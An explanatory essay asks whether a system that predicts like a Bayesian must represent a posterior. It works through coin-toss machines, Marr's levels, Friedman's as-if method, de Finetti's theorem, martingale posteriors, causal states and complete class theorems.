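# As-if Bayesianism: does predicting well amount to representing a posterior?

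## What does it mean to behave as if one were Bayesian?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. A friend of Thomas Bayes published his essay on the idea in 1763, two years after Bayes died, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later developed the idea into a general theory. Statisticians now use the method to learn from data, economists to model choices under risk, and cognitive scientists to model how people see, move and judge.

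A system is *as-if Bayesian* if its outputs match those of a Bayesian reasoner, however it produces them. Its inner workings may be unknown, or look nothing like the textbook calculation. Statisticians, decision theorists and philosophers of cognitive science disagree about whether being Bayesian requires anything more, and about how anyone could find out.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin may be bent, so nobody knows its bias, θ (theta), which is the chance that it lands heads on any one toss. A fair coin has a bias of 0.5. The bias is a physical property of the coin. A person's degree of belief, for example in the claim that the bias is near 0.7, is what philosophers call a *credence*. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla illustrates the difference with a coin whose chance of heads is 0.3 and an observer who wrongly thinks it is fair, and whose credence in heads is therefore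 0.5. Credences should still obey the axioms of probability. They lie between 0 and 1, the credences across all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each.

Bayes' rule fixes how a credence should change when data arrive:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis (say, that θ is 0.7) and D is the data (the tosses so far). P(H) is the *prior*, the credence in the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(H|D) is the *posterior*, the credence in the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

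The rule leaves the prior open. The simplest choice for the coin is a uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally credible. Bayes argued that it was the right prior for complete ignorance, though he seems to have had doubts. Statisticians call it Bayes' postulate to distinguish it from his theorem, according to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*. A different prior leads to different predictions. Rasmussen (2016), in *Discrete Binary Distributions*, compares two learners who have each seen one toss, which came up heads. The learner with the uniform prior gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads, while the other, whose prior favours fair coins, gives it 4/7.

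Suppose ten tosses of the coin give seven heads. For a coin of bias θ, any particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has probability θ⁷(1−θ)³, which as a function of θ is called the likelihood. It is about 0.0022 when θ is 0.7 and about 0.0010 when θ is 0.5, so the observed sequence is about 2.3 times as probable under the first value as under the second. Under a uniform prior, the posterior is the likelihood curve scaled so that the area beneath it is 1. This posterior is a Beta distribution, one of a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shapes are fixed by two numbers. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). Each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second, so after seven heads and three tails the posterior is Beta(8,4).

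If the coin's bias is θ, the probability of heads on the eleventh toss is θ. The *posterior predictive* probability is the average of θ over its possible values, weighted by the posterior. *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls this model averaging. For Beta(8,4) the average is 8/12, or 2/3, slightly below the observed frequency of 0.7 because the uniform prior pulls the estimate towards 1/2. More generally, MIT's *Some Further Notes on Bayesian Statistics* (2015) shows that after h heads in n tosses the posterior is Beta(h+1, n−h+1), with mean (h+1)/(n+2). This mean is 1/2 before any tosses and approaches the observed frequency as the number of tosses grows.

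The posterior also determines probabilities that the prediction for the next toss does not, such as the probability that the coin favours heads (θ above 0.5). For Rasmussen's learner with the uniform prior, this probability is 0.75 after one head in one toss and about 0.89 after seven heads in ten, when the posterior is Beta(8,4). The prediction for the next toss is 2/3 in both cases.

### Four machines

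Consider four machines. Each takes in the tosses one at a time and displays a probability that the next will be heads.

The *list machine* applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible biases, each stored with a probability. The probabilities start out equal. After a head, the machine multiplies each probability by the corresponding bias, and after a tail, by 1 minus that bias. It then divides every probability by the new total. To predict, it multiplies each bias by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose the list has eleven biases, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After seven heads in ten tosses, the bias 0.7 has a probability of 0.29, 0.6 has 0.24, 0.8 has 0.22 and 0.5 has 0.13, and the machine displays a prediction of 0.667. A short list only approximates the smooth curve, but the error is small, and with 101 entries it doesn't affect the first six decimal places.

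The *counting machine* has no list. It keeps two counts, heads and tosses, and displays (h+1)/(n+2).

The *correcting machine* stores its last prediction p and the number n of tosses so far, but not the number of heads. It starts with p = 1/2 and n = 0. When a new toss x comes in (1 for a head, 0 for a tail), it adds (x−p)/(n+3) to p and then adds 1 to n. This is an ordinary error-correcting rule whose steps shrink as tosses accumulate. It agrees with the counting machine because p always equals (h+1)/(n+2), where h is the number of heads so far. After the new toss, the prediction should be (h+1+x)/(n+3). Since h+1 = p(n+2), this equals (p(n+2)+x)/(n+3), which simplifies to p + (x−p)/(n+3).

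The *table machine* records the tosses and looks up the record in a printed table that somebody filled in beforehand. The table grows fast with the number of tosses it covers, but a table for a dozen coin tosses is manageable.

After seven heads in ten tosses, three of the four displays show 8/12 and the list machine's shows a close approximation. Suppose the eleventh toss is a head.

| Machine | What it stores after seven heads in ten | What it does after one more head | New prediction |
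|---|---|---|---|
| List | A probability for each possible bias | Multiplies each probability by its bias and rescales | 9/13, or about 0.692, given a fine enough list |
| Counting | h = 7, n = 10 | Adds 1 to both counts | (8+1)/(11+2) = 9/13 |
| Correcting | p = 8/12, n = 10 | Adds (1 − 8/12)/13 = 1/39 to p, and 1 to n | 26/39 + 1/39 = 9/13 |
| Table | The ten tosses | Finds the row for the eleven tosses | 9/13, as printed |

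The algebra guarantees the same agreement for every other sequence. As long as the table had a row for the sequence, someone who saw only the displays could not tell which machine was which.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT, supplied the vocabulary that most people now use for this kind of difference. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he distinguished four nearly independent levels at which one needs to understand the nervous system, and by 1982 he had settled on three. The *computational* level concerns what a system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The *algorithmic* level concerns how it represents inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The *implementational* level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

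Marr's own example was a cash register. It computes a sum because only addition meets all the requirements for how prices should combine: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, and so on. How it adds is a separate question. If it uses Arabic numerals and carries the ones, it uses the same algorithm as a child adding with a pencil, though the two have no physical parts in common.

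The coin machines are all alike at the computational level. They all turn a record of tosses into (h+1)/(n+2), and in each case the justification is that this number follows from a uniform prior and Bayes' rule. They differ at the algorithmic level, where one stores a list, another two counts, another a prediction and a count, and another the raw record with a table. Machines that use the same algorithm can still differ at the implementational level. For example, chips, gears or a clerk could all carry out the counting algorithm.

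The literature is inconsistent about whether "Bayesian" describes the computational or the algorithmic level. Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain*, place it at the algorithmic level. For them, the computational problem in perception is only to get from a noisy input to an estimate, and Bayesian methods are one class of solution among several, alongside regression and look-up tables. They define a system as performing Bayesian inference if it updates the probability of a hypothesis by executing Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, observe that people who call the mind Bayesian often mean something at the computational level, an account of why behaviour is the way it is. They think a good fit between a Bayesian model and the data tempts people to draw conclusions about the algorithm, so they propose a separate hypothesis, that the algorithm explicitly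 applies Bayes' rule.

By that standard, the list machine is clearly Bayesian and the table machine is clearly not. The counting machine is harder to classify. It never multiplies a prior by a likelihood, but adding a head to its counts changes Beta(8,4) to Beta(9,4), exactly as Bayes' rule would. One could call this a shorthand for Bayes' rule or arithmetic that happens to agree with it, and the word "explicitly" does not settle which description is right.

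Xue and Rahnev accept that models with and without Bayes' rule may give identical outputs, in which case their hypothesis is neither supported nor weakened until new data separate the models. They advise experimenters to vary many things at once. In a task where people judge the tilt of a striped patch, four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast make 64 conditions, enough to separate models that would look alike over a handful. The most developed tests concern how confident people feel about what they have just seen. In these tests, they report, models in which confidence follows the strength of the evidence have done better than models that apply Bayes' rule. They call this preliminary, and two of the three studies they cite for it are their own. More tosses would not help tell the coin machines apart, and only a different task or a look inside the case could do so.

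### Friedman's billiard player

Economists ran into the same situation in the 1940s and decided that, for their purposes, they didn't need to examine the mental process behind people's choices. The standard theory of choice under risk holds that a person gives each possible outcome a utility, weights it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total, its *expected utility*. Hardly anyone visibly does this. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, quotes Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage's 1948 reply that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". On this view, the theory only has to predict accurately enough for its purpose, whether or not people know the odds or psychologists find any trace of the calculation.

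Friedman's 1953 essay on the method of economics made the idea famous with the example of an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the angles and calculates with them almost instantly. Nobody believes he does this, but we trust the hypothesis because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert.

Friedman's argument allows the behavior to arise "by some route or other," so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know the route. He acknowledged this, since his aim was to predict the behavior of firms and markets. He also held that a hypothesis must include a statement of where it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. Likewise, a claim that something is as-if Bayesian is incomplete unless it specifies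 the range of inputs and how close the match has to be.

Savage's 1954 book derives the theory from axioms about preference, and Starmer stresses that its main purpose was to help people decide well. Savage allowed only that it might also serve, within suitable limits, as "a crude and shallow empirical theory" of what people do. He and Friedman had gone further in a 1952 paper, treating the intuitive appeal of the axioms as indirect evidence that people obey them. Starmer objects that people can accept a principle without acting on it. He suggests that a well-supported theory of how the mind chooses could connect acceptance to behavior, but using one would be a major departure from the as-if method.

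### Three claims

Suppose a person, brain or program predicts coin tosses exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Calling it Bayesian could mean any of three things.

In one sense, a system behaves as if it were Bayesian when its outputs match a Bayesian's over some range of inputs. All four coin machines meet this standard. Much of the evidence about human perception is of this kind. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge which of two ridges was taller by sight, by touch, or by both together. From the spread of the judgements with each sense alone, they worked out how precise a Bayesian observer would be with both, and their subjects came very close. Colombo and Seriès, who discuss the experiment, argue that it does not follow that the subjects or their brains carry out that calculation.

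A stronger claim is that the internal states encode a posterior. The counting machine arguably meets this standard, because its two counts, 7 and 10, determine Beta(8,4), from which one can calculate the 0.89 probability that the coin favours heads. The correcting machine arguably does too, since multiplying p by n+2 gives back the 8. It needs n as well as p, because one head in one toss also gives a prediction of 2/3. The table machine's record of tosses also determines the posterior, but so would a video of the tosses, and few people would say that a video has beliefs about the coin's bias. The line is unclear even for people. Rescorla notes that Bayesians usually take credence as a primitive notion and do not try to define what it is for someone to have one credence rather than another.

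The third claim is that the system computes with the posterior, so that the posterior helps produce its behaviour. Colombo and Seriès find both of the stronger claims in the "Bayesian coding hypothesis" of the neuroscientists David Knill and Alexandre Pouget, according to which the brain performs Bayesian inference and also represents sensory information as probability distributions. Realists and instrumentalists about Bayesian models disagree, roughly, over whether a good match in outputs is reason to believe either claim. The third claim is plainly true of the list machine, because changing one entry in its list shifts its next prediction accordingly. To work out how probable it is that the coin favours heads, it only has to add up the entries above 0.5. The counting machine's two counts contain enough information to answer the same question, but it has no procedure for doing so, and somebody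 would have to add one.

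## Do good predictions fix a prior and a posterior?

The counting machine cannot compute the probability that the coin favours heads, but the predictions it would display after every possible record of tosses determine that probability. The mathematics behind this is the strongest argument for attributing a prior and a posterior to a system that predicts well.

### The best possible predictor

Suppose a factory makes coins of varying bias. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it repeatedly and asks a machine for the probability of heads before each toss. She scores each prediction by its *log loss*, which is −log q if the machine gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. A confident prediction adds very little to the loss when it is right and a lot when it is wrong. Developers train language models to minimise the same quantity, usually called cross-entropy.

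Let p be the probability that the next toss is heads, given the tosses so far, for a coin from this factory. If the machine displays q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q).

The slope of L is (q−p)/(q(1−q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p. By the ordinary rules of probability, p is the average of θ over the coins that the factory might have supplied, weighted by how probable each one is after the tosses so far:

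p = ∫ θ π(θ | tosses) dθ.

Here π is the distribution of biases in the factory. This average is the posterior predictive, so the machine that displays it has the lowest expected log loss. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves the same result for any family of prediction tasks that differ in some unknown quantity.

If the factory makes coins of every bias equally often, the best display after seven heads in ten tosses is 2/3, with an expected loss of 0.6365 (using natural logarithms). Displaying the observed frequency, 0.7, has an expected loss of 0.6391.

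The prior in this theorem describes the factory, and the proof does not require the machine to contain a copy of it. Agarwal and colleagues call the result "architecture-agnostic" because it defines the best function without showing that any particular system can learn it. The theorem also applies strictly only at the minimum loss. Any one ordering of seven heads and three tails has a probability of about 0.00076, so a machine that displayed 1/2 after that ordering, and the right value after every other, would raise its average loss on the eleventh toss by only about 0.00004.

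### From predictions back to a prior

Now suppose we have only the machine, without the factory. Its rule is *complete* if it gives a prediction after every possible record, however long. Multiplying successive predictions gives a probability for any finite sequence. For the counting machine, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. According to a theorem of Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea, every complete rule fixes exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences in this way. In *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) use the theorem as the foundation of an approach in which the forecaster chooses her predictions directly, without first choosing a prior.

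Under the counting machine's rule, heads, tails, heads also has probability 1/12 (1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4), as does tails, heads, heads. The order of the outcomes never affects their joint probability, so the sequence is *exchangeable*. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give two conditions that together are equivalent to exchangeability. The prediction must not depend on the order of past outcomes, and, whatever the record so far, swapping the next two outcomes must not change their joint probability.

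The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability brings a prior with it. For any infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails, there is exactly one distribution π over biases such that every sequence with h heads and t tails has the probability

P = ∫ θʰ(1−θ)ᵗ dπ(θ).

The probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a bias from π and then tossed a coin with that bias, though nobody needs to have done so. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn that holds white and coloured balls in a proportion that is unknown but not random. The prior expresses an observer's information about that proportion. In the theorem, θ is the share of heads in the whole infinite sequence, and π is the distribution the rule implies for that share.

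For a coin, the probabilities of runs of heads are enough to determine the prior. The probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ under the prior, which statisticians call the prior's nth *moment*, and two different distributions between 0 and 1 cannot share all their moments. For the counting machine, this probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1). The uniform prior has exactly these moments, so it is the only prior that gives the machine's predictions.

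The same argument yields a posterior. After seven heads in ten tosses, the machine's predictions for the remaining tosses are themselves a complete, exchangeable rule, so de Finetti's theorem applies again. The probabilities that the next one, two and three tosses all land heads are 8/12, 8/12 × 9/13 and 8/12 × 9/13 × 10/14, and the pattern continues for longer runs. Only Beta(8,4) has these moments, and it is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

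*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the general result that coherent exchangeable prediction "is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown law". Its theorem includes a technical condition on infinite sums of probabilities, which the coin machines meet. The theorem does not determine which prior to use, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out. Different exchangeable rules imply different priors. Sometimes the form of the rule identifies the prior's family. For coin tosses, Fortini and Petrone report a result of Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker that if the prediction always rises in a straight line with the observed frequency, the prior must be a Beta distribution.

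### Rolling the predictions forward

Recovering a posterior from moments is awkward. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) describes a more direct method, *predictive resampling*, which needs only the machine's displays.

After seven heads in ten tosses, the counting machine displays 2/3. We can simulate a toss with a 2/3 chance of heads and feed the result to the machine as if it were real. The display changes to 9/13 after a head or 8/13 after a tail, and we use the new probability to simulate the next toss. After several thousand simulated tosses, we record the share of heads, then return to the real record and start again. The final shares differ from run to run, and over many runs they follow Beta(8,4) very closely. The share is above half in about 89 per cent of the runs.

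The method rests on a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Fong and colleagues take it to show that Bayesian uncertainty comes from missing observations. Anyone who had seen every toss of a coin would know its bias, so uncertainty about the bias is uncertainty about the unseen tosses. They illustrate this with ten measurements from a bell curve with an unknown mean. They used the predictions to simulate 1,000 more measurements, repeated this many times, and found that the final estimates of the mean were distributed almost exactly as the usual posterior.

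The spread comes from feeding the imaginary tosses back in. If every toss had a fixed 2/3 chance of heads, every run would end near 2/3. The size of the spread depends on how far new tosses move the machine's prediction. After one head in one toss the counting machine also displays 2/3, but another head would move the display to 3/4 instead of 9/13. The resampled shares then vary more, and only 75 per cent of them are above half. For large samples of real-valued measurements, Fortini and Petrone derive a formula for the width of the posterior from the size of these movements.

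For the runs to settle down, the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their current probabilities, has to equal the current prediction. Here, 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. One can test a trained language model for this property by comparing its predictions before and after adding its own samples to the text.

All exchangeable rules satisfy the martingale condition, but so do some non-exchangeable ones. Fong and colleagues apply predictive resampling to these too, and call the resulting distribution a *martingale posterior*. It matches the ordinary posterior when the predictions come from a prior and Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) proposes a weaker condition, so that inference can start from more prediction algorithms.

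### How many predictions does it take?

De Finetti's theorem requires the complete prediction rule, but no one can observe infinitely many predictions. The first prediction fixes only the prior's mean. A machine with a uniform prior and one whose prior puts all its weight on a fair coin both start at 1/2. After one head, the first displays 2/3 while the other still displays 1/2, so a second prediction distinguishes them.

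The predictions for the first n tosses fix only the first n moments of the prior, so more predictions narrow the choice of prior but never settle it. Suppose a machine considers only two biases, 0.211 and 0.789 (more exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12), and starts with equal probabilities for both. This prior has the same first three moments as the uniform prior, so the machine makes the same predictions as the counting machine for the first three tosses. After three heads, it displays 0.778 and the counting machine displays 0.8. After seven heads in ten tosses, it displays 0.786 and the counting machine displays 0.667. Its probability that the coin favours heads is then 0.995, compared with 0.89 under the uniform prior.

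A longer list delays the disagreement. Six suitably chosen and weighted biases match the first eleven moments of the uniform prior, so a list machine that used them would display the same predictions as the counting machine after every record of up to ten tosses. But after seven heads in ten tosses, it would give a 0.91 probability that the coin favours heads.

Predictive resampling has the same limitation. Suppose the table machine's printed table covers records of up to twelve tosses. After seven heads in ten tosses, one can use its predictions to simulate only three more, so the final share of heads is 7/13, 8/13, 9/13 or 10/13. All four are above half, so the method gives a probability of 1 that the coin favours heads. One could add rows to the table in many ways, each implying a different posterior for the same first ten tosses.

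Experimenters can therefore test whether the predictions they have sampled from a system are consistent with a given prior. To identify a single prior, they also have to assume something that constrains the predictions they have not seen, for example that the prior is a smooth curve or belongs to the Beta family.

### A rule with a fixed step

Some complete rules don't fit any prior over a coin's bias. Suppose an engineer simplifies the correcting machine so that its prediction always moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. The prediction starts at 0.5. After heads and then tails it goes to 0.55 and then 0.495. After tails and then heads it goes to 0.45 and then 0.505.

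Any prior over a fixed bias θ gives the same prediction after heads-tails as after tails-heads, because the likelihood is θ(1−θ) in both cases, so no such prior can produce this rule. The rule does meet the other condition for exchangeability, because the next two tosses are as likely to be heads-tails as tails-heads, whatever the earlier tosses were.

The fixed-step rule also satisfies the martingale condition. If the current prediction is p, the next one is p + 0.1(1−p) with probability p and p − 0.1p with probability 1−p, which averages to p. In *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021) study a family of rules that includes this one, usually called exponential smoothing. Sequences that follow these rules are *conditionally identically distributed*, which means that, given the tosses so far, every future toss has the same probability of heads.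 Exchangeable sequences share this property, but they are also stationary, which means that their probabilities do not depend on when one starts counting.

Predictive resampling therefore works on the fixed-step rule, but it implies a belief about the coin that few engineers who used the rule would accept. The steps shrink only when the prediction gets close to 0 or 1, so a run can settle only at one of those two values. After a head and then a tail, 49.5 per cent of the runs end with practically nothing but heads and the rest with practically nothing but tails. The implied belief is that the coin always ends up stuck on one side.

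The distribution of final shares doesn't determine the predictions either. A machine that moves a fifth of the way at each toss, starting from 0.5, also ends at 0 or 1 with equal probability, but it displays 0.6 after one head instead of 0.55. A machine that gives equal prior probability to a two-headed and a two-tailed coin has the same distribution of final shares, but displays 1 after one head. More generally, Berti and colleagues point out that the long-run distribution fixes all the probabilities for exchangeable sequences, but not for the wider class.

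### Would a drifting coin fit?

People use fixed-step rules when they think what they are tracking may change. A coin whose bias drifts in the right way can fit such a rule.

Suppose an observer starts with Beta(4.5,4.5) as her distribution over the current bias. After a head, Bayes' rule gives her Beta(5.5,4.5), which has a mean of 0.55. Because the coin's bias may drift before the next toss, she then multiplies both numbers by 0.9, which gives Beta(4.95,4.05), a wider distribution with the same mean. The two numbers always add up to 9 before a toss and 10 after it, so each toss moves the mean a tenth of the way towards the outcome. She therefore makes the same predictions as the fixed-step machine after every possible record.

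The drift has to widen her distribution without moving its mean, and she may need to let the form of the drift depend on earlier tosses. The fixed-step rule makes heads as probable on the hundredth toss from now as on the next. Assuming that someone occasionally swaps the coin for a fresh one doesn't fit this rule, because after a long run of heads, a possible swap would make heads less probable on the later toss.

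Another observer thinks that each toss changes the coin. In his theory, the bias was exactly 0.5 at the start, and it moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after every head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after every tail. He always knows the current bias, which equals the prediction on the display.

The two observers agree on every prediction, so they give the same probability to every sequence of tosses, and no number of tosses could favour one theory over the other. But they disagree about the coin. After a head and then a tail, both predict heads with probability 0.495, yet the first observer gives probability 0.49 to the coin's bias currently being above one half, while the second is certain that it is not.

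This kind of ambiguity affects models with hidden states in general. In such a model, something unseen changes from step to step and influences what one observes. A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far, so it is defined only relative to a choice of hidden states. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any process that produces pairs of symbols can be modelled as two agents responding to each other, each with its own hidden memory, even if no agents were involved in producing it.

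Ehrlich and colleagues also show how to describe the two agents as a single system with one hidden state. If each agent has three memory states and the first responds to an alphabet of three symbols, an observer who tracks the combined system needs 26 numbers to specify her belief state. An observer who tracks the agents separately needs only 10, if their initial states are uncorrelated.

### Causal states

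We can describe a predictor's situation without choosing a hidden variable. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group all the histories that give the same probabilities to every possible future, and call each group a *causal state*. Once we know which group a history belongs to, its other details make no difference to prediction.

For the fixed-step machine, the causal state is the current prediction, because every later prediction depends only on that number and the tosses still to come. The two observers agree about this state even though they disagree about the coin's bias. For the counting machine, specifying the state takes two counts. One head in one toss and seven heads in ten tosses both give a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, but the probability of two more heads is 1/2 after the first record and 6/13 after the second, so the two records belong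 to different causal states.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove, for processes whose statistics do not change over time, that causal states predict as well as the complete history does. They also prove that no equally good set of states needs less memory on average, and that any equally good set that needs only as much is the same set under different labels. *Taxonomy of Prediction* calls the resulting model an exact solution to the problem of optimal minimal prediction. (*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) uses it to classify different kinds of predictor.)

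One step in the proof shows that any other set of states that predicts equally well must divide the histories at least as finely as the causal states do, apart from histories with zero probability. The internal state of a perfect predictor therefore always determines the causal state, and with it the probability of every future. For example, a machine that matches the counting machine forever must be in different internal states after one head in one toss and after seven heads in ten, even though it displays 2/3 both times.

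This result is stronger than matching outputs might suggest, but it leaves a lot open. The internal states can differ in ways that don't affect prediction, as when the table machine records the order of the tosses. Shalizi and Crutchfield observe that one could elaborate the internal states without limit and still generate the same observed process. The result also covers only predictors that are right about futures of every length. A system that has to predict only the next ten tosses can treat two histories alike if they differ only in what they imply for the hundredth toss from now.

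### A posterior over what?

For an exchangeable sequence, the complete prediction rule fixes a posterior over the long-run share of heads, a quantity that the tosses themselves define. If the sequence is not exchangeable, several distributions can fit the same predictions. After heads then tails, the fixed-step rule is consistent with certainty that the bias is 0.495, with a broad Beta distribution around that value, and with a martingale posterior that puts all its mass on 0 and 1. Each is correct for a different quantity, and the predictions alone cannot show that the system tracks one of these quantities rather than another.

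Good predictions do fix a distribution over future observations, and Berti and colleagues think that is enough. On their interpretation, Bayesian inference means treating whatever one does not know as random and finding its distribution given the available information, and the unknown can be the next observation. A forecaster who chooses her predictions directly is then "certainly Bayesian", whatever probabilities they imply for the sequence. By that standard the fixed-step machine is Bayesian too, though it has no prior over the bias of a fixed coin. Anyone who wants "Bayesian" to mean that a system weighs hypotheses about the world will need a stricter standard. For Agarwal and colleagues, the posterior is over the unknown quantity in each task, not over the network's weights, and they describe their claim as one about the network's input-output function.

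One of their tasks shows how much an implied posterior can differ from a stored one. Each sequence uses a secret code that pairs 20 input symbols with 20 output symbols, one to one. The predictor sees some of the pairs and must then predict the output for a new input. After five pairs, 15! (about 1.3 trillion) codes remain possible, and the posterior gives each the same probability. The posterior predictive is much simpler, giving probability 1/15 to each output that has not yet appeared.

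A machine can make this prediction by crossing off the outputs it has already seen. Multiplying its predictions for the remaining inputs in turn, 1/15 × 1/14 × 1/13 and so on, gives every remaining code a probability of 1/15!. The machine's predictions therefore imply the whole posterior, although the machine stores only a list of fifteen unused symbols.

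## Can any sensible behaviour be redescribed as Bayesian?

The machines discussed so far display probabilities. Most systems that people call Bayesian instead make a guess, pick an option or move a hand, and an observer has to work backwards from what they do. The statistician Abraham Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that working backwards nearly always succeeds. If a decision procedure is not the best choice for any prior, then under what he called "some weak conditions" there is another procedure that is the best choice for some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth turns out to be. Statisticians call results of this kind complete class theorems.

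### Four ways to use a signal

Suppose a hidden switch is set to 0 or 1, and a device has to guess which. The device receives a signal, also 0 or 1, which matches the switch with probability 0.8. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A rule's *risk* at a given switch setting is its average loss there. Four rules map the signal to a guess without any randomness.

| Rule | Risk if the switch is at 0 | Risk if the switch is at 1 |
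|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always guess 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always guess 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oppose the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher at any setting and lower at one or more. Following the signal dominates opposing it. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it, and every rule here except opposing the signal is admissible. Admissibility is a weak standard, since even "always guess 0", which ignores the signal, meets it only because no other rule has zero risk when the switch is at 0.

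Let p be the prior probability that the switch is at 1. Averaged over the two settings, the risk of following the signal is 0.2 whatever p is. The average risk is p for always guessing 0, 1−p for always guessing 1, and 0.8 for opposing the signal. Following the signal therefore has the lowest average risk whenever p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and statisticians call it *Bayes* for each of those priors.

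An observer who starts with p = 0.3 and applies Bayes' rule assigns setting 1 a probability of 0.63 after a signal of 1, and 0.10 after a signal of 0. She guesses 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so she copies the signal. A wire from the signal to the output would produce the same guesses. Its output matches Bayes' rule for a prior of 0.3, and equally for 0.5 and 0.79, though it stores none of these numbers. A more accurate signal makes the prior harder to infer from the guesses. If the signal were right 99 per cent of the time, copying it would match Bayes' rule for every prior from 0.01 to 0.99.

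### Why an admissible rule is Bayes for some prior

We can plot each rule as a point, with its risk at setting 0 on the horizontal axis and its risk at setting 1 on the vertical axis. A device can also choose between rules at random. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between following the signal and always guessing 0, its risks are (0.1, 0.6), halfway between the points for those two rules. The possible mixtures fill a four-sided figure with the four rules at its corners. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, calls this the risk set.

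A better rule lies further left, further down or both. A rule is admissible if no rule in the figure is better. The admissible rules make up the figure's two lower-left edges, from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) and from there to (1, 0).

Choose any admissible point and draw a straight line through it so that the whole figure lies on the upper-right side of the line. The supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees such a line at every boundary point of a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The random mixtures make the risk set convex. The line has an equation of the form

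aR₀ + bR₁ = c,

where R₀ and R₁ are the two risks. If the line slopes downwards, a and b have the same sign, and we can rescale them so that they are positive and add up to 1. They are then a prior. Every point on the line has the same average risk under that prior, and no point of the figure has a lower one, so the chosen rule is Bayes for it.

Many lines pass through the corner at (0.2, 0.2) without cutting into the figure. The steepest runs along the edge towards (0, 1) and gives setting 1 a prior probability of 0.2. The shallowest runs along the other edge and gives it 0.8. The rule that tosses a coin is in the middle of the first edge, where only one line fits, so it is Bayes only for a prior probability of 0.2. At (0, 1), a vertical line also touches the figure and gives setting 1 no weight, but tilting the line slightly gives it some weight without cutting into the figure.

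With three settings the figure is a solid and the line becomes a plane, but the argument is the same. Rougier states that, in problems with finitely many states, observations and actions, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The "if" half holds because a rule that dominated a Bayes rule for such a prior would have a lower average risk under that prior, but the Bayes rule already has the lowest possible.

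The proof uses no facts about the device's internal workings. The prior is the slope of a line that an observer draws on a diagram of all the rules the device might have followed, most of which it never followed.

### Trading the prior against the cost

The prior and the cost of an error enter the average risk only as a product, so we can raise one and lower the other without changing which rule comes out best. Suppose one observer gives setting 1 a prior probability of 0.5 and thinks that both kinds of error cost 1. Another gives it 0.2 but thinks that missing a 1 costs 4. Each should guess 1 whenever

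P(signal | 1)/P(signal | 0) × p/(1−p) × (cost of missing a 1)/(cost of missing a 0)

is greater than 1. The last two factors multiply to 1 for both observers (1 × 1 for the first, 1/4 × 4 for the second), so they make the same guess after every signal, however reliable it is. They disagree about the switch, though. After a signal of 1 that is right 80 per cent of the time, the first observer's posterior for setting 1 is 0.8 and the second's is 0.5. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off at burnt toast could be the work of an engineer who expected frequent fires or of one who feared rare ones.

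We can learn just as little from estimates about how errors are penalised. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best estimate is the posterior mean, and Rougier points out that this holds for an uncountable family of such penalties. For example, a device that estimates a room's temperature and humidity should report both posterior means, even if an error in one matters a hundred times more than an error in the other. He calls this either the most attractive or the most disturbing feature of the estimate.

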